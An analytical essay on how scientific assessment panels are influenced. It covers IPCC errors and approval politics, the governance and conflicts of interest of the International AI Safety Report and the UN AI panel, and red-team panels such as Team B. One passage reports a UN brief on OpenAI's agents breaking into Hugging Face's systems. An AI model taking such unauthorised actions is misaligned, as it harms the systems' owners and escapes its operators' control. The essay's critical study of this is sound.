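The InterAcademy Council traced the claim through the published comments. None of the six experts who reviewed the section in the first draft criticised it. In the second draft, David Saltz noticed that the glaciers disappeared by 2035 in one sentence but still covered 100,000 square kilometres in the next. The authors later noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler questioned the claim and pointed to research on glaciers that seemed to be growing in the western Himalaya. The authors replied that they couldn't obtain the papers,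 and the review editors did not make them change the text.

The Indian government's reviewers did better. In their comments on the draft summary, they called the statement "a very drastic conclusion" and asked the authors to support it or delete it. The authors removed the box containing it, and the false date never reached the final summary. Even a government with a stake in playing down a danger can be right about an error.

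Nothing in the comments suggests that anyone planted the date for gain. The chapter had drawn 1,553 comments, so busy authors could easily have overlooked the two that mattered. The panel then made things worse by taking more than a month after the error became news to issue an official statement, which did not say whether there had been an error.

### Rapid ice flow

In the same year, the report on physical science probably understated another danger. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the panel thought existing models could not predict it. The report disclosed the omission and added that faster flow might raise the upper end by 10 to 20 centimetres, or more, but many people remembered the figure of 59 centimetres.

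Other choices lowered the upper sea-level figure further. Climate scientists writing on RealClimate (2010) pointed out that the report projected warming of up to 6.4°C but assumed only 5.2°C for its upper sea-level figure, which lowered that figure by about 15 centimetres. Stopping at 2095 instead of 2100 lowered it by another five. Sea level had risen 50% more over the previous 40 years than the models would have predicted.

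Mongabay's *Observed sea level rise ice melt far outpaces projections* (2008) covered a US government report that already described the IPCC's earlier range as conservative. In 2021 the IPCC projected a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres.

The IPCC's 2007 assessment gave no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet, although earlier assessments had given figures. Government pressure doesn't seem to explain the omission. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), which draws on interviews and IPCC documents, attributes it partly to new research that had made the ice sheet's future less certain. It also blames the way the panel selected authors and organised them into writing groups, which made agreement harder to reach.

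When a scientist who doesn't trust the models leaves out a number, the missing contribution counts as zero in the total. This makes the total a less cautious guide for someone planning a sea wall, even though the omission can seem cautious to the scientist.

### The 2010 review

The glacier error and leaked emails from climate scientists led the United Nations and Pachauri to ask the InterAcademy Council for an independent review. The Council worked under a $950,000 contract with the UN Environment Programme, one of the panel's two parent bodies, so the review's sponsors had an interest in a favorable result. The Council concluded that the process had been successful overall, but many of its findings were unwelcome.

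Besides formal criteria for choosing authors, its recommendations included:

- review editors who use their authority, and a written summary of the most serious comments so that authors don't lose them among thousands of trivial ones
- stricter rules for sources that have not been through peer review
- written comments from governments before an approval session begins
- a single term for the chair, and an executive committee that includes three independent members.

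The Council also found that the panel had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors. Critics had questioned Pachauri's work as an adviser and board member for energy companies, but the Council did not investigate their claims. It distinguished a conflict of interest, which normally involves a financial gain or loss, from a strong opinion. It argued that a panel should generally exclude people with conflicts but can balance strong opinions by appointing people who hold different ones.

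The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 and the procedures for applying it that November. Its leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff now have to disclose relevant interests. The policy doesn't cover the delegates who approve the summary, because their job is to represent an interest. The panel set up an executive committee, but filled it with its own leaders and left out the independent members. It kept line-by-line approval of the summary, although the Council had suggested that approving it section by section might be faster and leave less room for political interference.

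### Too cautious or too alarming?

Several scholars argue that the panel tends to understate risk even when no government interferes. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues found in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that assessments had underestimated at least some of the main features of global warming, particularly in the reports on physical science, and had overestimated less often. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Because scientists value restraint, they hold dramatic findings to a higher standard.

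A simple model shows how this could bias an honest expert. Suppose a scientist's best estimate of sea-level rise is 60 centimetres, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If larger errors are more embarrassing, and overstatement and understatement are equally so, the scientist does best by reporting 60. If each centimetre of overstatement is three times as embarrassing as a centimetre of understatement, the best report is the 25th percentile, or about 47 centimetres. A conflict-of-interest form would not reveal this bias, because the scientist has no financial stake.

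James Hansen, a climate scientist who feared that sea level could rise by metres, recalled being challenged to name a colleague who shared his view (Hansen, 2007). He couldn't immediately name one, even though many had expressed deep concern to him in private.

Writing assessments in groups may add to the problem. In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues studied assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They concluded that scientists writing an assessment feel pressure to present a united view, and so tend to settle on whatever they can all accept. If the most worrying possibility is also the most disputed, it is the most likely to be left out.

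There is also some good evidence for the opposite charge, that the panel exaggerates. The glacier date was an exaggeration, and the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency found that the 2007 summary on impacts emphasized harm more than the full report did. Governments had agreed to that emphasis. It is defensible in a document meant to warn of risks, but it can mislead readers who take the summary for a balanced list. The agency also concluded that the errors did not affect the report's main findings.

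Neither side has shown a consistent bias across all the panel's publications. In 1990 the panel projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued as usual. The world then warmed by slightly less than 0.2°C per decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the panel had assumed. Brysse and colleagues examined only some of the panel's predictions, and researchers who look for underestimates may choose the cases where they are easiest to find. The argument that the panel is too cautious is strongest for processes that models handle badly, such as the collapse of ice sheets. Readers therefore have better reason to ask what a range leaves out than to add a fixed amount to every estimate.

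### Can governments disown what they approved?

Defenders of line-by-line approval say it is worth the lost detail because governments can't later reject text they agreed to word by word. The InterAcademy Council found that most people who answered its questionnaire considered governments' commitment to the text important, even though the approval process drew more criticism than any other stage. According to the study *Politics of approval*, the approved sentences later appear in ministers' speeches and shape climate negotiations. A summary written by scientists alone might be more complete but have less effect.

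But governments have disowned text they had approved. In October 2018 they approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and the United States immediately said accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Two months later, at a climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and agreed only to "note" it. In 2025 the US government kept its officials away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou and published a rival climate report, and in January 2026 it announced that it would leave the panel.

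Approval therefore makes rejecting the science more awkward but doesn't prevent it. The dispute at Katowice was over a verb, and the four countries did not get the findings rewritten. A new administration that rejects its predecessor's whole climate policy will feel little embarrassment about rejecting a sentence its predecessor accepted.

The value of the bargain also depends on what governments remove. In 2014 they cut material from the summary about who was emitting and how well international agreements worked, but readers could still find it in the full report. The harm would be much greater if governments cut the estimate of the danger itself, or if the full report were secret. A panel could reduce the harm by publishing the scientists' draft beside the approved summary, so that everyone could see what the negotiations had changed.

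### The fight over the timetable

A government that can't change a report's findings may still be able to delay the report. Since 2024 the IPCC has repeatedly failed to agree when to publish the three main reports of its seventh assessment. The dispute is about whether they should be ready in time for the *global stocktake*, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that is due to end in late 2028 and is meant to guide national targets and climate finance.

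Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa describes the sixth failure in a row. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the loudest in wanting the reports on impacts and mitigation to appear after the stocktake. An envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty". By the end of the week, delegates had reduced the choices to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
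|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Oil exporters have an obvious motive to keep a report on cutting emissions out of the stocktake, but there are also honest reasons to wait. Writing for the Third World Network, a campaign group, Bomzan (2026) argues in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that the faster schedule would leave less than three years for the work, because the panel selected its authors only in August 2025. The technical phase of the stocktake also ends in June 2028, before the reports on impacts and mitigation would appear under any of the four options. An observer therefore can't tell whether a government that votes for delay wants better science or wants the science to have less influence.

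The dispute then spread to the budget, because some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour a particular timetable. Without a budget for 2027, much of the panel's work would have stopped. At an online meeting in December, governments agreed only a partial budget, which the chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. This is some evidence for the complaint that hurried procedures disadvantage poorer countries.

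The IPCC announced in a press release that its work could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) noted that Robert Vautard, an IPCC co-chair, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions. Governments again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later schedule have got one without winning a vote.

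## Scientific panels on AI: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Two international bodies now assess AI roughly as the IPCC assesses climate change, but unlike the IPCC, neither lets governments approve its text. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

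A government that can't delete sentences from a panel's report may still influence who writes the report, who pays the writers and which questions they study. AI companies can try to influence the same choices, and they also supply much of the evidence.

### One chair and thirty governments

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, for which Bengio had "ultimate responsibility". More than 30 writers, mostly from universities, research institutes and non-profit groups, jointly had full discretion over its content.

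Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Saudi Arabia and the European Union, nominated members of an advisory panel. The published list does not include the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The nominees gave technical feedback but had no veto.

Eighteen companies also reviewed a full draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So did 30 organisations listed as civil society, although one of these, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate. Readers can see who the reviewers were, but can't tell from the names which comments changed the text.

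This arrangement protects the report from a hostile government but gives the chair a lot of power. A chair who leaned towards alarm could pick like-minded writers, and no vote would prevent it. Bengio did include people who disagree with him, such as Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, a writer. Both are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly.

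The British government funds the International AI Safety Report. According to a procurement notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), the government's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat and needed an outside organisation to employ the writers. The department awarded the £720,000 contract directly to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

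*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes how Bengio's roles overlap. In July 2025, Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the same AI Security Institute. The fund later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. When asked about this in the House of Lords, the government said that the board has no part in choosing grants, but did not say what interests its members had declared. Officials prepared a conflicts assessment for the Mila contract but have not published it.

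Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio. That seems fair, because Bengio was publicly warning about AI well before these grants. But the head of a safety non-profit has something to gain when governments worry about AI, and outsiders can't see how the British government took that into account.

### Forty members and a vote

The UN General Assembly created its panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep large technology companies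 at a distance. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that didn't explain how the panel would set its own rules. At the IPCC, by contrast, all member governments meet to decide the rules.

An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people. He chose them for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No country has more than two members.

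In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members for three years by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although two Americans sit on it. Ukraine supported the initiative but was concerned that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest. The only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI models.

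Governments influenced the content most clearly through the mandate, which limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. The preliminary report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and military uses of AI in chemical and biological technology. Because the panel can't make findings about such systems, a government building them has no need to get those findings softened.

### Who controls the text

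| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of authors | The chair | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints |
| Funding | The British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Final say over the text | The chair and writers | The 40 members |
| Interests | Unpublished assessment of the Mila contract | Members disclose them to the UN, which has not published them |
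| Dissent | Described in the text where the writers think experts disagree | A general disclaimer, and some disputes among outside researchers |

The UN's FAQ states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) likewise claims full discretion over the content. The panel writes that "the members affirm their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", presumably meaning "unanimous", and adds that it does not expect any member to endorse every point.

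That disclaimer doesn't reveal how many members disagreed, or about what. A warning that 38 of the 40 members accept deserves more weight than one that 22 accept. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden make a similar complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), and point out that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements. The panel does describe some disputes among outside researchers. For example, it contrasts estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years with a scenario in which output rises tenfold. But readers can't tell where the members themselves differ.

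The UK government said the 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The report's writers still decide which disagreements to mention.

Accounts differ on who runs the UN panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, while Tucker and colleagues write that the secretariat is based there. UN documents largely support Tucker and colleagues. According to the FAQ, the office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, which also has members from other UN agencies. The preliminary report lists nine staff from the office, including Gill, who handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. It also lists nine rapporteurs from elsewhere in the UN system and three drafting staff from the United Nations University.

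The drafting staff answer to the panel on the substance of the text, which gives the members some protection. But the office that coordinates their work has its own policy agenda and raises the panel's money. Tucker and colleagues reasonably want a clearer separation between the two.

### Company employees as authors

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. None of the panel's 40 members works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Oweke doubts that governments can protect the panel from the industry's influence when a tenth of its members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

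All members serve in a personal capacity. A UN official told reporters that they would not be paid for the work, according to Citizen Portal. They therefore still depend on their usual income, and those who work for a company can tell which findings would embarrass it without being given instructions.

The four employees can't outvote the panel's other 36 members, but any one of them could block a sentence if the panel drops every sentence that a member opposes. If the panel overrules small minorities, the four can do little. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish the threshold it uses.

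In a box on open-source AI, the panel names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat, all made by companies that employ panel members. Any history of open-source AI would include Llama. GigaChat is a less obvious choice, although it appears in a list of examples from many regions. The source cited for it is a post by a Sberbank company. The mention may be entirely innocent, but readers can't check without published declarations or a list of who drafted what.

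There were other ways to use the industry's knowledge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a separate advisory council for companies and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group. The International AI Safety Report uses developers as reviewers, who can correct technical mistakes but have no share in the final decision. It probably loses little by limiting them to that role.

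### Donors and declarations

The UN panel names its donors but doesn't disclose how much they gave. Tucker and colleagues note that it also doesn't separate money from in-kind help, or disclose any conditions attached to either. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. The amounts still matter, because a panel can more easily risk offending a donor who covers 5% of its costs than one who covers 60%. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions so that no donor pays for a particular piece of work.

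These critics have connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the critics' laboratory receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Unlike the panel's members, the critics disclosed all these connections alongside the article.

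Members of the UN panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. Guterres told their first meeting that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would help keep their advice impartial, according to the United Nations. Kahl writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including stepping aside from a decision. The weakness is that outsiders can't see any of this. Tucker and colleagues compare three other systems and favour the European Medicines Agency's for the UN panel. The agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and an IPCC committee reviews declarations in confidence.

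On 25 September 2026 the news site Byline Times published an investigation into the panel's funders and contacts. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. By early December no independent confirmation or public reply from the members had appeared.

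Declarations are meant to find conflicts, so an acknowledgement of conflicts doesn't prove that anyone skewed the report. It matters more whether the members concerned stepped aside when the panel discussed those companies. A tie to a developer's former backer is usually a weaker motive for bias than a salary from the developer. The direction of that bias is also harder to predict, because the same donor may support both an AI company and the people who warn about it.

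### Judging developers by their own evidence

Both bodies summarise existing research, and developers produce much of the research on the most advanced models. The UN panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so without independent assessment the assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues object that the panel relies on similar evidence for its own claims without explaining how it corrects for the source.

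The UN panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos model describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in the OpenBSD operating system, and a rise in security fixes to the Firefox browser from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, traces the panel's claims about Mythos to two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which develops Firefox and takes part in Anthropic's programme for testing the model.

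Although this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the technology, outsiders can inspect the repairs and confirm that the flaws were real, because OpenBSD and Firefox are public software. The repairs don't show how many false alarms the model raised or how much people helped it, and Anthropic has an interest in omitting both. The panel also called the Firefox increase 1,000%, although its own figures imply at least 1,300%, which suggests that nobody recalculated it.

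Bengio and colleagues also depend on developers for evidence, but they sometimes say so in the same sentence as the claim. For example, they attribute their finding that state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations to "security analyses by AI companies". This adds four or five words and lets readers discount the claim if they wish.

Reading more studies doesn't remove the bias if every developer selects results in the same way. In the earlier example, a noisy test flags a dangerous model 60% of the time. If ten developers each have a dangerous model and publish a single run, a panel will see about six warnings and four passes. If each instead runs the test five times and publishes only a passing result, the panel will see about nine passes and no warnings. Even a careful summary of those nine results would be badly wrong. The panel would need the unpublished runs, or outside assessors with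 enough access to repeat the tests.

The two bodies also do not provide independent checks on each other. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its remark about developer goodwill. Besides Bengio, two panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to that report. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

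### Choosing the topics

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They left out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition had covered. They say they did this after consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

The UN panel gives less explanation. Tucker and colleagues ask why its preliminary report emphasises advanced models and catastrophic risk, and note that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The complaint is only partly fair, because the panel also covers children's safety, farming, jobs and the dangers of poor translation, including a system that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. But the panel doesn't explain how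 it ranked these subjects, so outsiders can't tell whether the ranking reflects considered judgement or the preferences of a few members.

In July the panel listed the environment, child safety and governance among possible subjects for shorter *thematic briefs*. Its first brief, dated 21 September 2026, instead covered an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, question the choice and criticise the panel's "structural opacity". They argue that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model. They cite, for example, the phrase "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which does not mention the company that ran the agents.

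The incident was an obvious subject for a brief, and the panel had said that it would respond to events. In the brief, the panel acknowledged that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices" and discussed legal liability. An investigator can ask both why the agents attacked and why OpenAI left them able to do so. The critics are right that emphasis matters, because readers who blame the model may ask less of the company. The brief seems clearer about dissent than the July disclaimer. The panel wrote that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

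Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes the related complaint that the panel's description of AI leaves out the people who set its goals. The panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", whereas in 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The omission is weak evidence of industry influence on the panel, because the OECD itself had dropped "human-defined" in 2023.

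If the UN panel's briefs concentrate on the most advanced models, as the International AI Safety Report does, bias and privacy may get less attention from both.

### A report every year

AI moves too fast for the IPCC's cycle of six or seven years. The UN panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold in one year and more than a thousandfold in six. Even an annual report goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, METR's result for the Mythos preview was about six times as long.

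The International AI Safety Report team had already begun publishing shorter updates in October 2025, because the field was changing too quickly for a single yearly report. The UN panel's briefs serve the same purpose, but Oweke warns that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports. The panel released the Hugging Face brief in an "advance unedited" version about two months after the incident.

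Working quickly leaves less time for review. The UN panel produced its preliminary report within three months of its first meeting, with one three-day gathering in person and more than 60 online meetings. The report shows some signs of haste. Its summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body gives a figure of roughly 60%, starts from 1940 and limits the claim to the United States. Two rounds of expert review would probably have caught this, although the IPCC's wrong date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers passed through two rounds.

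A hurried panel is also easier for an interested party to mislead. Members with a week to check a claim will tend to use whatever evidence is ready, and developers can have polished evidence ready on the day they release a model. But a fixed yearly deadline makes it harder for governments to keep a report out of a negotiation, as some have tried to do at the IPCC. The UN panel must present its findings each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups.

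The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is meant for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. That gives the members about ten months, which is enough time for a round of outside review if they choose to hold one.

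## Red-team panels: Team B and the Climate Working Group

Readers of the UN panel's first report can't tell where its members disagreed. One remedy is a *red-team panel*, a group appointed to attack an existing assessment and argue the opposing case. In AI, "red team" more often means people who test a model by trying to make it misbehave.

### Why appoint critics?

Groups of experts can settle on an answer too early. As the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the American intelligence agencies unanimously concluded in 1962 that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't put long-range missiles in Cuba. Spy planes then found missiles there.

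Once a group has agreed, its members have reasons to keep agreeing. Senator Malcolm Wallop argued in 1978 that experts "acquire interest in positions painstakingly built and long defended", and hedge so carefully that they can later point to a paragraph that fits whatever happened. A lone dissenter also risks looking foolish, which may be why James Hansen's colleagues shared their fears about sea level only in private. A mandate to criticise reduces that risk, because criticism is then part of the job. According to an essay in Time, where people routinely criticise every plan, they feel less ashamed to be criticised and less afraid to raise concerns.

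But an interested party may appoint the critics and choose them to get a particular answer. Two American panels make a good test because their sponsors wanted opposite corrections. Team B's sponsors thought in 1976 that official estimates understated Soviet military strength, while the Climate Working Group's sponsor thought in 2025 that official accounts overstated the danger from climate change.

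### Team B

Every year the CIA and the other intelligence agencies estimated the strength of Soviet nuclear forces for the president. They had made large errors in both directions. In 1957 they forecast up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had four by then. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and other public figures, believed that US intelligence agencies were still underestimating the Soviet threat. In August 1975 it proposed that outsiders analyse the same secret data. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Two of the three outside teams studied technical questions about air defences and missile accuracy. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives.

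Accounts differ on who chose the members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) found that members of the advisory board took an active role in the selection. The team's chairman, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote in *Team B* (1986) that the CIA recruited the members and that Bush selected him on the advice of CIA staff.

By Pipes's account, he took only two names from the CIA's list of candidates and added seven of his own. The CIA turned down two others he proposed. His choices included Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. That agency had consistently taken a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA. Pipes asked officials whether they wanted judges or advocates, and they told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate.

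Team B concluded that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons as a means of victory and did not accept *mutual assured destruction*, the doctrine that nobody can win a nuclear war because each side could still destroy the other after being attacked. It accused CIA analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It also warned that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly.

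### How the claims turned out

Garthoff compared Team B's claims with later evidence and concluded that virtually all its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Mobile defences against missiles | The Soviet Union would field them | It never did |
| SS-20 medium-range missiles | Possible conversion to intercontinental range was a "serious concern" | No conversions |
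| Military spending | A continuing build-up, unconstrained by the civilian economy | Leaders had just cut back the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

Team B also treated a lack of evidence as a warning. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and the team considered this ominous. By that reasoning, the team would have seen a threat whether or not intelligence found such a program.

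Garthoff had worked on CIA estimates and the CIA published his account, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his loyalties don't affect how many bombers the Soviet Union built.

Team B's defenders point to the agencies' earlier record. Wallop complained that their estimates had seemed out of touch with Soviet programmes for ten straight years, and the missile forecasts of the 1960s support him. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in 1978 that the idea of a Soviet drive for superiority had gone "from heresy to respectability". The Senate committee criticised Team B but agreed that the official discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints extracts from the team's report and argues that some of the analytical faults the team identified persist.

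The agencies had underestimated the missile build-up, as Team B's defenders say, but this doesn't make Team B's forecasts any better. According to Garthoff, official estimates from the mid-1970s onwards generally overstated the threat, so Team B was pushing them further from the truth. Its claims about Soviet intentions are harder to settle. Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could win a nuclear war, though he concedes that nobody can fully resolve the question.

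Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, justified high estimates on different grounds. "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business," he told the Los Angeles Times (1993), because "you can't afford to be wrong". That may be a good reason to prepare for an unlikely attack, but not to tell the president that the attack is likely. Senator Gary Hart, who called the exercise camouflage for a political effort, wanted the official estimate to give the CIA director's best judgement of what would happen.

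### A predetermined verdict

The Senate committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. Moynihan replied that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

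Moynihan's argument justifies appointing one-sided critics, but it also means their verdict carries no information by itself. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an official estimate is much too low, and an impartial panel would warn of this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it weren't. Its warning should raise the reader's probability to about 63%. A warning from a panel whose members would give it either way should leave the probability at 30%. The reader can learn from such a panel only through its evidence and arguments, and must be able to check them.

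Accounts differ on how much Team B changed the official estimate. Pipes recalled that the CIA's December draft matched his views on every essential point. The Senate committee rejected a press claim that the estimate had turned "around 180 degrees", and Garthoff attributes the few specific changes to new evidence. But he thinks the exercise encouraged the military intelligence chiefs, who already held similar views, and made some CIA statements more equivocal.

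The two technical teams were more useful. The Senate committee found that they and the agencies had genuinely exchanged views, and it judged the teams' contribution constructive. These teams had the same sponsor as Pipes's team but narrower questions, which probably left less room for members' politics to influence their conclusions.

### The Climate Working Group

In early 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to assess climate science. All five were known for questioning prevailing views on the climate. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist had recommended Christy to the White House for a different role. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) reports that, at about the time Wright formed the group, the White House dismissed more than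 400 scientists who were working on the next national climate assessment. Those scientists might have answered the group's criticisms.

The group met in secret at least 18 times. The Energy Department published the group's report on 29 July 2025, the same day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its *endangerment finding*. Most federal climate rules depend on this 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. In the report, the five researchers argued that warming from carbon dioxide "might be less damaging economically than commonly believed" and that aggressive efforts to limit it could do more harm than good.

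More than 85 scientists and other experts published a 459-page rebuttal, calling the report biased and full of errors. Some researchers whose work the group had cited complained that it misrepresented their findings, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2025), a campaign group that was suing the government over the panel. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the federal government, published a 135-page assessment that found the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

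The Energy Department replied that its critics were trying to silence scientists who had merely pointed out that climate science was "far from settled". A government may reasonably want someone to challenge a dominant scientific view, since mainstream assessments can exaggerate, as the IPCC did when it gave a false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. But others found that error by checking a specific claim against evidence, and the experts who checked the Climate Working Group's claims mostly rejected them.

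### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions, as The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump’s climate agenda* explains. An agency that sets up a group of outsiders to advise it must generally:

- balance the points of view on the committee, and guard against undue influence by whoever appointed it
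- announce its meetings and let the public attend
- keep minutes and make its records available.

The act exempts committees that the CIA sets up or uses, so it gave the public no right to see what Team B was doing.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025. The Energy Department argued that the group had only exchanged facts with an official, which the act allows, and that the case no longer mattered because the department had disbanded the group. In September Judge William Young rejected the claimed exemption. He found that the report contained policy advice, and wrote that calling it a mere literature review "borders on sophistry".

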